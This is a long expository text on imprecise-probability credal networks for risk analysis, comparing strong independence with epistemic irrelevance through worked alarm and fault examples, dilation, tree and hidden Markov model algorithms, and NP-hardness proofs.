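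Adding a node for the unknown parameter builds the link into the graph. For the two copies, the new node has two states, "p is 0.1" and "p is 0.5", with a vacuous credal set because nothing is known about which is true. Arrows run from it to both evaluators, whose probabilities are exact once the state is known. The network then gives the correct range of 0.09 to 0.25 under both strong independence and epistemic irrelevance. Mauá and colleagues proved that the two concepts give the same bounds whenever all nodes without parents are vacuous and all other probabilities are exact.

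Two states are enough here only because p(1 − p) increases throughout the interval from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5. If p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, the largest value would still be 0.25, at p = 0.5, but the two ends would give only 0.09 and 0.16, so the parameter node would also need a state for p = 0.5. With a shared parameter, then, checking the ends of the intervals is not always enough to find the bounds, as it is in separately specified networks.

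## Warning signs observed later: updating a hidden state

Many dangerous conditions are hidden, and people learn of them only through later signs such as an alarm. An analyst then wants bounds on the probability of the condition given the sign. With such evidence, strong independence and epistemic irrelevance can give different bounds even on a simple chain, and they can require very different computing times on larger trees.

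### One alarm

Suppose the probability that a system has a hidden fault is between 0.05 and 0.2. An alarm sounds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 if the fault is present and between 0.05 and 0.15 if it is not. If the alarm sounds, how likely is the fault?

The *generalized Bayes rule* applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the joint credal set and takes the smallest and largest results. Let f be the prior probability of the fault, a the probability of an alarm if the fault is present, and b the probability of a false alarm. Then

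P(fault | alarm) = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b).

This rises with f and a and falls with b, so the bounds are

lower: 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.17
upper: 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

If the alarm stays silent, the same rule gives 0.006 to 0.105.

The interval after an alarm is wide because three uncertainties multiply. The prior odds of a fault are between 1 to 19 and 1 to 4, and an alarm multiplies these odds by a/b, which lies between 4 and 18. The highest final odds are therefore about 21 times the lowest. The prior contributes a factor of 4.75 to this ratio, the false-alarm rate 3 and the sensitivity 1.5. The false-alarm rate is the easiest of the three to measure, since the system has no fault most of the time. If tests showed it to be exactly 0.1, the interval would shrink to 0.24–0.69.

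An analyst can't get the right answer by bounding the top and bottom of the fraction separately. The probability of a fault with an alarm is at most 0.18, and the probability of an alarm is at least 0.0775, but dividing one by the other gives more than 2. The two extremes need different values of f and a. Mauá and colleagues write the rule as an equation that avoids this problem. The lower bound is the number μ for which

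min { P(fault and alarm) − μ × P(alarm) } = 0,

where the minimum is over the whole credal set. If μ is above the smallest conditional probability, some distribution makes the expression negative, and if μ is below it, none does. For a fixed μ the expression has no division in it, which makes it much easier to minimise on a large network.

### A second alarm

A second alarm of the same quality also sounds. The new bounds depend on how the two alarms are related once we know whether the fault is present:

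| Relation between the alarms, given the state | Probability of a fault if both sound |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.46–0.99 |
| Non-negative dependence | 0.11–0.99 |
| The second copies the first | 0.17–0.82 |
| Unknown dependence | 0.07–1 |

Two independent alarms multiply the odds by (a/b)², which is between 16 and 324. If the second alarm is a copy of the first, it doesn't change the odds any further, because it sounds exactly when the first does.

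Under unknown dependence, the upper bound of 1 is reached when the false alarms never coincide, so there must be a fault if both alarms sound. The lower bound is reached when the false alarms always coincide, so both sound with probability 0.15 when there is no fault, and the true alarms coincide as rarely as possible. Since each alarm detects 60% of faults, both may sound for as few as 20% of them. The probability of a fault is then 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.15), or about 0.07.

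A second alarm can therefore make a fault less likely. With non-negative dependence, the lower bound on the probability of a fault is 0.11, below the 0.17 for a single alarm. The probability is this low if the alarms detect faults independently but share every false alarm, for instance because steam sets off both sensors. Both alarms then sound for 36% of faults, but they also both sound 15% of the time when there is no fault.

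If one alarm sounds and the other stays silent, assuming independence gives a probability interval of 0.02 to 0.68, which leaves the analyst less certain than before observing either alarm.

Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same figures for the independent alarms. The graph has one parent, the fault, and the alarms are its children, a structure called *naive Bayes*. Mauá and colleagues proved that the two concepts always agree on this structure, whichever variable the question is about and whichever children the analyst has observed. In this example, the fault's probability is lowest when each alarm has its lowest probability of sounding if the fault is present and its highest if the fault is absent. Neither choice depends on what the other alarm did, so the result is the same even though epistemic irrelevance allows such dependence.

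### Observations that widen the interval whatever they are

The freedom does matter in the following case. A fault is present with a probability of exactly 0.1. A test is positive with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.1 if there is not. After a positive test, the probability of a fault is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. A clerk logs each positive test with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The network is a chain, fault → test → log.

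The analyst knows that the test was positive and now looks at the log. Under strong independence, the probability of a fault stays at 0.5. Under epistemic irrelevance, the clerk's rate may depend on whether there is a fault, as long as it stays between 0.6 and 0.9. The exact probability then becomes an interval, whatever the log contains. If the log has an entry, the lower bound is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 and the upper bound is 0.6. If the entry is missing, the bounds are 0.2 and 0.8.

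This is dilation in its full sense, meaning that every possible result of an observation widens the interval. De Cooman and colleagues derived it for all chains of this form in which the first two variables have exact probabilities and the last has an interval. The original pair of alarm results is not dilation, because the intervals after an alarm and after silence do not contain the prior interval of 0.05–0.2.

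A standard example uses two tosses of a coin. Each has a probability of heads of exactly one half, but how the tosses depend on each other is unknown. After the first toss is observed, the probability of heads on the second can be anything from 0 to 1, because the second may always match the first or always differ from it. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, credit Seidenfeld and Wasserman with the first systematic study of dilation, in 1993.

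### Is dilation a defect?

Many people find it absurd that evidence should reliably make someone less certain. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) discusses a coin example in which a probability of one half becomes the interval from 0 to 1 whichever way the coin lands. According to the paper, the original probability seems too precise, the later interval seems too imprecise, or both.

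Dilation can also make a decision maker willing to pay to avoid information. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision. Suppose that repairing the system costs $55,000 and leaving a fault unrepaired costs $100,000. Before looking at the log, the engineer expects to lose $50,000 by not repairing and therefore leaves the system alone. After looking, the worst expected cost of not repairing is $60,000 or $80,000, depending on the log, so an engineer who judges each option by its worst expected cost pays for the repair either way. Such an engineer should be willing to pay up to $5,000 to avoid seeing the log.

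According to Pedersen and Wheeler, some critics take dilation as a refutation of imprecise probability and return to single numbers. Others keep the intervals but no longer update on everything they learn. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, for example, always used the most precise estimate available, which avoids dilation but breaks with Bayesian conditioning.

Changing the updating rule creates other problems. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that other rules can produce the reverse effect, contraction, in which the interval narrows whatever one learns. This is at least as strange, since a person could gain precision just by deciding to look. Contraction cannot happen under the generalized Bayes rule in ordinary experiments with finitely many results. Under the distribution that gives the fault its lowest prior probability, 0.05, that prior is an average of the fault's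 probability after an alarm and its probability after silence. At least one of the two must be 0.05 or less, so the lower bound cannot rise in both cases. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) proves general results of this kind and treats dilation as one motive for studying rules that do allow this narrowing.

Pedersen and Wheeler defend dilation by examining its cause. It can occur only if the evidence leaves open some interaction between the two events, so it cannot occur when they are known to be independent in the ordinary sense under every distribution in the set. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most sensational examples rest on an equivocation, because they describe the events as independent while using a credal set that lets them interact.

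This defence works well for the log. If the clerk sees only the test result, the clerk's rate cannot depend on the fault, and the analyst should assume strong independence and stay at 0.5. If the clerk might have noticed other signs of trouble, an entry could be evidence for a fault or against it, and the analyst does not know which. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 then describes the situation correctly. The engineer does lose out, but as much because of a worst-case decision rule as because of the interval.

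Strong independence in a network does not entirely prevent dilation. If we independently toss a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, the probability that they match is exactly one half, whatever the bias. If the fair coin lands heads, the probability of a match becomes the other coin's probability of heads, which is unknown. This does not violate Pedersen and Wheeler's condition, because a match and the fair coin's result are independent only if the other coin is also fair.

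### Evidence whose lower probability is zero

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence, so it fails for any distribution that gives the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose someone may have switched the alarm off. We know nothing about how likely this is, except that it is unrelated to the fault. An alarm that is off never sounds, so the lower probability of hearing it is now 0, while the upper probability is still 0.3.

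The most cautious rule, *natural extension*, gives a vacuous result whenever the lower probability of the evidence is zero, so the interval for the fault becomes 0 to 1. *An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models* (2012) explains that *regular extension* discards the distributions that give the evidence zero probability and conditions the others on the evidence. Here it gives 0.17 to 0.82, as before, which is clearly the better answer because anyone who hears the alarm knows that it is on. Natural extension also jumps abruptly, since both rules would give 0.17 to 0.82 if the probability that the alarm is on were at least 0.001.

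*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* favours regular extension when the credal set contains candidates for one true distribution. It adds that the imprecise Dirichlet model, a successful method for learning probability intervals from counts, depends on this rule and would produce only vacuous results under natural extension.

Sometimes every distribution gives the evidence a probability of zero. De Bock thinks it is reasonable to conclude that the model is at least partly wrong, since a supposedly impossible event has happened. Regular extension, as usually defined, is also vacuous in this case. De Bock prefers to keep the network's local assessments. For example, if a model gives overheating a probability of zero but includes an interval for the probability of a shutdown given overheating, that interval should still apply after the system overheats.

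A probability of zero is not always a mistake. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives the example of two quantities with a joint normal distribution. Every exact value of one quantity has probability zero, but learning that value still leaves a valid distribution for the other. The paper describes beliefs by the set of bets a person would accept. With this description, conditioning on events of probability zero causes no difficulty.

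### An algorithm for trees

Real warning systems have more than two signs. A fault may raise the temperature, which sets off one alarm and damages a part whose noise an operator may report. This graph is a tree, so the 2010 algorithm of de Cooman and colleagues can compute the bounds under epistemic irrelevance. It finds the μ in the equation above by trial and error. For the lower probability of a target event, it works as follows:

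1. Choose a trial value μ between 0 and 1.
2. Start at the leaves, the nodes without children. For each observed leaf and each value of its parent, record the lower and the upper probability of the observation. For an unobserved leaf, record 1 for both.
3. Move up every branch that does not contain the target. At each unobserved node, multiply the lower numbers from its children, separately for each value of the node. Then find the smallest expected value of this product that the node's credal set allows, for each value of its parent. Do the same with the upper numbers and the largest expected value. At an observed node, count only the observed value.
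4. At the target, give the event a score of 1 − μ and every other value a score of −μ. Multiply the positive score by the lower numbers from the children and the negative scores by the upper numbers, and take the smallest expected value for each value of the parent.
5. Continue from the target up to the root in the same way. At each node, multiply positive results by the lower numbers from the other branches and negative results by the upper numbers.
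6. At the root, a single number remains. If it is positive, μ is too low, and if it is negative, μ is too high. Adjust μ and repeat.

For the two independent alarms, the fault is both the root and the target. The lower numbers for a fault multiply to 0.6² = 0.36, and the upper numbers for no fault multiply to 0.15² = 0.0225. With μ = 0.5, the worst prior is 0.05, and the result is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.36 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.0225 ≈ −0.0017.

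The trial value is too high. With μ = 0.4 the result is about +0.002, so the lower bound lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Further rounds give 0.46.

In each round the algorithm does one small calculation per node for each value of its parent, and it never revises a choice made lower down. The work per round is therefore proportional to the number of nodes. Twenty rounds of halving the range find the bound to within one part in a million. The numbers from branches without the target do not depend on μ, so the algorithm computes them only once. If an ancestor of the target is observed, the algorithm can also ignore everything above that ancestor. The method uses regular extension, so it requires only that the evidence have a positive upper probability.

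Step 4 relies on epistemic irrelevance. The algorithm uses the lowest probability of the evidence for one value of the target and the highest for another. Under strong independence, both calculations may have to use the same fixed probability.

### Earlier alarms and later alarms

A *hidden Markov model* is a chain of hidden states in which each state has an observable sign. The system in the earlier example starts safe, becomes compromised at each step with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1, and stays compromised with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Here, an alarm of the usual quality may also sound at each step.

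| Question | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm at step 1: is the system compromised at step 2? | 0.16–0.63 | 0.16–0.63 |
| Alarm at step 2: was the system compromised at step 1? | 0.11–0.49 | 0.09–0.54 |

The concepts agree when the evidence comes before the state in question, as they did for chains. Mauá and colleagues used the same backward argument to prove this for the last state of every hidden Markov model, whatever signs the analyst has observed.

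When evidence arrives later, the probabilities that give a bound can depend on the past. For example, after an alarm, the probability of an early compromise is lowest if the alarm detects a compromise from step 1 with probability 0.6 and a new one with probability 0.9. Epistemic irrelevance allows these detection rates to differ, but strong independence requires them to be equal.

The difference can be much larger than in this example. De Cooman and colleagues generated random chains of 5 to 100 yes/no variables, observed only the last variable and computed bounds for the first. The intervals were about 0.3 wider on average under epistemic irrelevance, and chain length made no difference beyond ten variables.

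Mauá and colleagues published a small counterexample in 2013 and again in 2014, and one of its figures is wrong. Restated in terms of faults, the example describes a machine that is faulty on day one with probability 1/4. It is faulty on day two with probability 3/4 if it was faulty on day one, and 1/4 otherwise. The day-one alarm sounds with probability 3/4 if the machine is faulty that day and 1/4 if it is healthy. Only the day-two alarm has imprecise probabilities. It sounds with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4 if the machine is faulty that day, and between 1/4 and 1/2 if it is healthy. The problem is to find the probability that the day-one alarm was silent, given that the day-two alarm sounds.

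Let v be the probability that the day-two alarm sounds for a faulty machine and u the probability that it sounds for a healthy one. Under strong independence, adding up the scenarios gives

P(silent on day one | alarm on day two) = (28u + 12v) / (40u + 24v).

The minimum is 4/7, or about 0.571, at u = 1/4 and v = 3/4. The maximum is 5/8.

Under epistemic irrelevance, u and v may also depend on the machine's state on day one. If it was healthy then, the day-two alarm sounds with probability at least 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/16. If it was faulty, the probability is at most 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 11/16. From these bounds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of at least 15/26 that the machine was healthy on day one, and so at least 7/13 (about 0.538) that its alarm was silent that day. The same method gives an upper bound of 11/17 (about 0.647) on the probability that the alarm was silent.

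The published lower bound of 13/28, or about 0.464, comes from a calculation that lets the day-two alarm depend on the day-one alarm as well as on the machine. The paper's own definition of the epistemic extension rules this out, because the day-one alarm has exact probabilities that must stay the same whatever the later alarm does. The conclusion still holds, because the corrected bound of 7/13 is below 4/7, but the gap between the two lower bounds shrinks from about 0.11 to about 0.03.

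De Cooman and colleagues tested an imprecise hidden Markov model on text from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. They corrupted some letters and used the model to infer each original letter from the corrupted text up to that point. For 95% of the 7,743 letters, it returned a single answer, which was right 95% of the time. For the other 374, it returned about three candidates out of 21 letters, and these included the right one 94% of the time. An ordinary hidden Markov model was right 94% of the time overall but only 65% of the time on those 374 letters, so the imprecise model gave several candidates where a single answer was unreliable.

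### Why strong independence makes trees hard

*Recent advances in imprecise-probabilistic graphical models* (de Cooman, De Bock and Van Camp, 2012) described updating a tree under strong independence as seemingly NP-hard. Mauá and colleagues proved that it was the following year. Their 2014 version of the proof needs only one variable with three values, whose probabilities are exact, and all the others are yes/no variables.

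The proof uses the *partition problem*, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. It is known to be NP-hard. Mauá and colleagues translate any such list into a tree, so a fast algorithm for the tree would also solve the partition problem.

The root of the tree takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each. It has one yes/no child for each number in the list, and each child has an observed leaf below it. For either value of its parent, a leaf shows its observed value with a probability between ε, a tiny positive number, and 1. The problem is to find the highest possible probability that the root is 3, given all the observed leaves.

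To reach the maximum, each leaf must have probability 1 given one value of its parent and ε given the other. This amounts to choosing yes or no for the parent, which corresponds to putting a number in group A or group B, so k numbers give 2ᵏ combinations.

The remaining probabilities turn sums into products. Divide every number by half the total of the list, so that the scaled numbers add up to 2, and let s be the sum of those in group A. Mauá and colleagues choose the children's probabilities so that, apart from a common factor and a negligible error from ε, the evidence supports root value 1 with weight 2⁻ˢ and root value 2 with weight 2⁻⁽²⁻ˢ⁾. The weight of root value 3 is the same for every grouping. The probability of value 3 is therefore highest when

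2⁻ˢ + 2⁻⁽²⁻ˢ⁾

is lowest. This sum has its minimum, 1, at s = 1, where the two groups are equal. If no equal split exists, the sum stays above 1 and the upper probability stays below a threshold that is easy to calculate.

For the list 1, 2, 3, the equal split {1, 2} and {3} gives root value 3 a probability of about 0.354. The next best split, {2} and {1, 3}, gives 0.348. If we can compute the upper bound precisely enough to tell these probabilities apart, we can answer the partition question.

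Under epistemic irrelevance, each leaf's probability may depend on the root, so it can be 1 whenever the root has value 3 and ε otherwise. This removes the difficulty, since no grouping is necessary. But most of the information is lost, because the upper bound is almost 1 instead of 0.354.

Mauá and colleagues list the cases in which the analyst escapes this choice:

| Question | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance | Same bounds? |
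| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes structure | Polynomial | Polynomial | Yes |
| Last state of a hidden Markov model | Polynomial | Polynomial | Yes |
| Any tree without evidence | Polynomial | Polynomial | Yes |
| Other questions in a hidden Markov model | Unknown as of 2014 | Polynomial | Not always |
| Any tree with evidence | NP-hard | Polynomial | Not always |

Trees without evidence are easy because only the target and its ancestors matter, and these form a chain that ends at the target. The fourth row concerns variables with three or more values. If every variable in a tree is binary, an older algorithm also handles strong independence in polynomial time, and it works on polytrees too.

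For other trees, de Cooman and colleagues suggest computing the bounds under epistemic irrelevance as a safe substitute for those under strong independence, because the substitute bounds can never be too narrow. They say these bounds may be crude, and for the partition tree the upper bound is nearly useless. Without further work, an analyst who gets a wide interval this way cannot tell how much of the width comes from the estimates and how much from the weaker assumption.

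## A graph with many causes: what exact bounds cost to compute

In a tree, each event has at most one direct cause, but most disasters have several. Suppose a risk graph has twelve yes/no variables, two of which are roots, with no parents, while the other ten have two parents each. A root needs one interval and every other variable needs four, one for each combination of its parents' values, so the graph has 42 intervals. It has 20 arrows, but a polytree with twelve variables has at most 11, so some pairs of variables must have more than one path between them.

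### Four trillion Bayesian networks

Under strong independence, an analyst can find exact bounds by brute force, computing the outcome's probability in the Bayesian network defined by each combination of interval endpoints. There are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, combinations, so a computer that evaluates a million networks per second would need 51 days. One more variable with two parents would multiply the number of combinations by 16 and increase the time to more than two years.

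To find the exact bounds, the analyst needs to consider only the ends of the intervals. The probability of a scenario is a product in which each local probability appears at most once. If we fix 41 of the 42 probabilities and vary the last one, θ, the probability of the outcome is therefore a + bθ for some constants a and b. This is a straight line, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the interval. From any starting values, we can thus move the 42 probabilities to an end one at a time without ever lowering the outcome's probability. With evidence, the probability becomes a fraction, (a + bθ)/(c + dθ). As long as the denominator stays positive, the fraction only rises, only falls or stays constant over the interval, so the bounds are still at the ends. The argument fails if one unknown number sets the probabilities of two variables. The product then contains θ², as with the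 two copies of an evaluator, where p(1 − p) was highest at p = 0.5.

The ends that give an upper bound are not always the upper ends. Cozman and Mauá use a version of the three prisoners puzzle as an example. A king decides independently whether to execute each of three prisoners. Prisoner 1 learns that exactly one of them will die, and a guard who knows the decisions then says that prisoner 2 will go free. If prisoners 2 and 3 will both go free, the guard names prisoner 2 with an unknown probability d. Let p₁ and p₃ be the original probabilities of execution for prisoners 1 and 3. Then

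P(prisoner 1 dies | the news) = p₁(1 − p₃)d / (p₁(1 − p₃)d + (1 − p₁)p₃).

If p₁ and p₃ are exactly one half and nothing is known about d, this probability lies between 0 and 0.5. If p₁ and p₃ each lie between 19/40 and 21/40, the upper bound rises to 441/802, or about 0.55. This bound is reached with p₁ at its upper end and p₃ at its lower end. Setting every input to its upper end gives only 0.5.

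### When the search is unnecessary

Many graphs need far fewer than 2⁴² evaluations, because the analyst can first delete every variable except the outcome, the observed variables, and the ancestors of these. If the outcome in the twelve-variable graph has only seven ancestors, including the two roots, and there is no evidence, 26 intervals remain. Brute force then evaluates 67 million networks, which takes about a minute. Observations also reduce the number of intervals. A variable with one observed parent needs only two of its four intervals, because the other two apply to the value that parent did not take.

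The direction of the influences matters even more. Suppose all twelve variables are failures, and no failure lowers either end of the interval for a later one. Without evidence, the final failure is then most likely when all 42 probabilities are at their upper ends and least likely when all are at their lower ends, so two ordinary calculations replace the search. Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance also give the same bounds, for the same reason as with redundant safeguards. This shortcut fails if, for example, a safety test lowers the risk by catching faults but also raises it by making the staff careless.

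A regular layout can also reduce the computation. If each variable's parents are the two variables just before it, each neighbouring pair acts like one state of a chain. The backward calculation for chains can then bound the last variable by choosing an end of each of the 40 non-root intervals, one interval at a time. Only the two roots have to be considered together, which leaves four combinations of their interval ends to compare.

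### A linear program for epistemic irrelevance

Epistemic irrelevance leads to a different calculation, in which the unknowns are the probabilities of complete scenarios. Twelve yes/no variables have 2¹² = 4,096 scenarios. Suppose that X has a probability between l and u for certain values of its parents. For every combination nd of values of X's non-descendants that includes those parental values, irrelevance requires

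l × P(nd) ≤ P(X and nd) ≤ u × P(nd).

P(nd) and P(X and nd) are both sums of the unknowns, so these conditions are linear. The probability of the outcome is also linear in the unknowns. The problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear inequalities is called a *linear program*, and standard software solves it in time polynomial in its size.

The size is exponential, however. Each additional variable doubles the number of unknowns, and a variable with eleven non-descendants requires two inequalities for each of 2,048 combinations. For graphs like ours, with two roots and two parents for every other variable, the two methods grow as follows:

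| Variables | Intervals | Bayesian networks to check | Unknowns in the linear program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 42 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 4,096 |
| 20 | 74 | 1.9 × 10²² | about 1 million |
| 30 | 114 | 2.1 × 10³⁴ | about 1 billion |

For twelve variables, the linear program has at most about 49,000 inequalities, which an ordinary computer can handle. At this size, the weaker assumption requires much less computation than brute force under the stronger one, and its bounds can safely substitute for the stronger assumption's bounds. With thirty variables, both methods are infeasible unless the graph has special structure.

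### Difficulty by shape of graph

Mauá and colleagues collected the known results in 2014. "NP-hard" and "NP^PP-hard" in the table describe the worst case for each graph shape, so exact bounds may be much easier to compute for individual graphs.

| Graph | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain, bounds on the last variable | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree without evidence | Polynomial | Polynomial |
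| Tree with evidence, yes/no variables | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree with evidence, three or more values | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree, yes/no variables | Polynomial | Unknown as of 2014 |
| Polytree, three or more values | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph of small treewidth | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General graph, even with yes/no variables | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

Epistemic irrelevance is easier to compute with on trees, thanks to the algorithm of de Cooman and colleagues, but strong independence is the only one of the two with a known fast method for polytrees of yes/no variables. Ordinary Bayesian networks of small treewidth are easy to compute with, so the difficulty in the second-to-last row comes entirely from the intervals.

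Under strong independence, the problem is no harder than the table's hardness results indicate. Cozman and Mauá list it as NP-complete for tree-like graphs and NP^PP-complete in general, which means that in each case it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it.

### The 2U algorithm for yes/no polytrees

Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published the fast method for yes/no polytrees, called *2U*, in 1998. It extends belief propagation, Judea Pearl's algorithm for Bayesian networks, in which each node passes short numerical messages to its neighbours. Removing an arrow from a polytree splits the graph in two, so one message can carry everything that one part implies about the other. For a yes/no variable, each message is a single number. The message down an arrow is a probability, and the message up an arrow is the ratio of the probability of the evidence below if the parent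 event happened to its probability if the event did not happen. With imprecise probabilities, each number becomes an interval, and the algorithm finds its endpoints by trying the endpoints of the incoming intervals.

For example, suppose that a breakdown has two possible causes. A has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and B has one between 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of a breakdown depends on which causes are present:

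| | B present | B absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A present | 0.8–0.9 | 0.4–0.6 |
| A absent | 0.3–0.5 | 0.01–0.05 |

An alarm sounds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9 if there is a breakdown, and between 0.05 and 0.15 if there is not. We hear the alarm and want to know how likely a breakdown is.

The messages from A and B put the probability of a breakdown between 0.109 and 0.377 before the alarm is taken into account. The message from the alarm is a ratio between 4 and 18, as in the earlier alarm example. Multiplying the odds of a breakdown by this ratio raises the probability to between 0.33 and 0.92.

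To bound the probability of cause A, the breakdown node passes up the ratio of the alarm's probability with A to its probability without A. This ratio also depends on B, a rival explanation. It is highest, at about 5.7, when B's probability is at its lower bound of 0.2, and lowest, at about 1.6, when B's probability is 0.4. The probability of A is therefore between 0.15 and 0.71. With eight intervals, brute force would have required evaluating 2⁸ = 256 Bayesian networks. 2U's advantage over brute force grows quickly with the size of the graph, because 2U only compares combinations within one variable's immediate neighbourhood at a time.

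The method does not work for variables with three values. A probability distribution over three values needs two numbers, so each message would be a region in a plane instead of an interval, and the number of corners of these regions can multiply from node to node.

The twelve-variable graph is not a polytree, so 2U does not apply to it directly. *Loopy 2U* repeats 2U's message passing on a graph with loops, in the hope that the messages converge. Cozman and Mauá describe the result as approximate and list another version for variables with more than two values.

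### Vacuous roots and exact probabilities elsewhere

The hardness results for the two concepts are connected by a lemma about networks in which every root is vacuous and all other probabilities are exact. As with the two evaluators that share an unknown probability, both concepts then give the same bounds on any non-root variable when there is no evidence. The proof by Mauá and colleagues is short:

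1. For each combination r of values of the roots, the exact probabilities determine the probability of the outcome, g(r).
2. Under epistemic irrelevance, the roots may have any joint distribution, so the probability of the outcome is some weighted average of the values g(r).
3. An average cannot exceed its largest member. The upper bound is therefore the largest g(r), and it is reached when the roots take that combination of values with certainty.
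4. Events that are certain are independent of each other, so this distribution also belongs to the strong extension. The same argument with the smallest g(r) gives the lower bound.

Under strong independence, an analyst can convert any credal network into such a network by adding a vacuous yes/no root for each interval as a selector. The variable has its upper probability if the selector is "yes" and its lower probability if it is "no". The twelve-variable graph needs 42 selectors. Mauá and colleagues note that one can do the conversion in a way that raises the treewidth by at most three. A fast algorithm for epistemic irrelevance would therefore also solve every problem under strong independence, so epistemic irrelevance is at least as hard as strong independence on general graphs.

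The conversion does change the bounds under epistemic irrelevance. In the example of two sources that each answer yes with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the probability of agreement was between 0.455 and 0.556. With selectors, the lemma applies, and the range shrinks to 0.50 to 0.52. Selectors encode the belief that each source has one of two fixed but unknown probabilities, so adding them for convenience also adds an assumption that a supporter of epistemic irrelevance may not want to make.

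### Why three values make polytrees hard

Mauá and colleagues use the lemma to prove that polytrees with three-valued variables are hard under both concepts. Like the proof for trees, this one translates the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. But this translation needs no evidence.

The construction scales the numbers so that they add up to 2, and builds a chain with one stage for each number. The chain starts in state 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/3 each. Each stage has two parents, the previous state of the chain and a vacuous yes/no root. If the root is "yes", which puts that stage's number v in group A, a chain in state 1 stays there with probability 2⁻ᵛ and otherwise moves to state 3, which it never leaves. If the root is "no", the same happens to a chain in state 2 instead.

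Let s be the sum of group A. At the end, the chain is in state 1 with probability 2⁻ˢ/3 and in state 2 with probability 2⁻⁽²⁻ˢ⁾/3. The sum of these probabilities is smallest, at 1/3, when s = 1. The upper probability of state 3 is therefore exactly 2/3 if an equal split exists and lower if it does not. For the list 1, 2, 3, the split {1, 2} and {3} gives state 3 a probability of 0.667, and the next best split gives 0.658. Since the roots are vacuous and everything else is exact, the lemma extends the result to epistemic irrelevance. The problem stays hard even if every probability in the network must be positive, so the hardness does not depend on events with probability zero.

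An older proof uses variables with many values. In lecture slides from 2008, de Campos and Cozman explain it with MAX-3-SAT, the problem of making as many as possible of m clauses, such as "x or not y or z", true at once. Vacuous yes/no roots represent x, y, z and so on. A number starts at a random value from 0 to m and passes down a chain with one stage for each root. If a root makes the clause with that number true, the number drops to 0. At the end, the probability of 0 equals 1 minus the number of unsatisfied clauses divided by m + 1. The upper probability of 0 therefore gives the largest number of clauses that can be true together, which is NP-hard to find.

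### General graphs and E-MAJSAT

In a general graph, even computing the probability of the outcome for one choice of interval endpoints can be hard. The standard proof that computing the bounds is NP^PP-hard uses *E-MAJSAT*. This is the problem of deciding whether the first k of a logical formula's n yes/no variables can be set so that more than half of all settings of the remaining n − k make the formula true.

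An E-MAJSAT problem translates directly into a credal network. The first k variables become vacuous roots, and the others become roots with a probability of exactly one half. Each AND, OR and NOT in the formula becomes a node whose parents determine its value, so the last node is true exactly when the whole formula is. For any setting of the first k variables, the probability that the last node is true is the share of settings of the remaining variables that make the formula true. The upper probability that the last node is true therefore exceeds one half exactly when the answer to E-MAJSAT is yes.

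For example, take the formula "x and (y or z), or else not x and y and z", with k = 1. If x is true, three of the four settings of y and z make the formula true. If x is false, only one does. The upper probability is therefore 0.75, so the answer is yes. We can count by hand with two or three variables, but with 50 choice variables and 50 coin flips, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to set the choice variables, and each involves counting among 2⁵⁰ outcomes. All the roots are vacuous or exact, so by the lemma the result also holds under epistemic irrelevance.

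Exact bounds are easy to compute for some restricted types of network, whatever their shape. In *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks* (2015), Cozman and Mauá study networks in which every non-root variable is a logical combination of its parents. If the only operation is AND, apart from negated roots, and the evidence and the question concern only events that happen, the bounds can be computed in polynomial time. The analyst removes whatever the evidence has settled, then multiplies the lower ends of the remaining intervals to get the lower bound and the upper ends to get the upper bound. In their example, a health condition occurs exactly when two risk factors are present, one with a probability of at least 1/2 and the other with a probability between 1/4 and 1/3. An illness occurs exactly when the condition and a third factor, with a probability of 1/5, are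 both present. The illness then has a probability between 0.025 and about 0.067, or exactly 0.2 once a doctor has observed the condition. The product form of the six-premise argument fits this pattern. Allowing OR as well makes the problem NP^PP-complete, even if the evidence still concerns only events that happen.

### Approximate bounds

A risk analyst rarely needs more than two correct digits, but even approximate bounds are hard to compute in general. De Campos and Cozman proved in 2005 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a maximum error, even on polytrees.

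Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon later found an exception for graphs of limited treewidth whose variables have a limited number of values. Under strong independence, their algorithm comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the true bound, in time polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/ε. Setting ε to 0.01, for example, keeps the error to at most 1%. In 2014, this was the only known guarantee of its kind for networks whose exact bounds are NP-hard to compute. Nothing similar was known for epistemic irrelevance, except where it agrees with strong independence or the graph is a tree.

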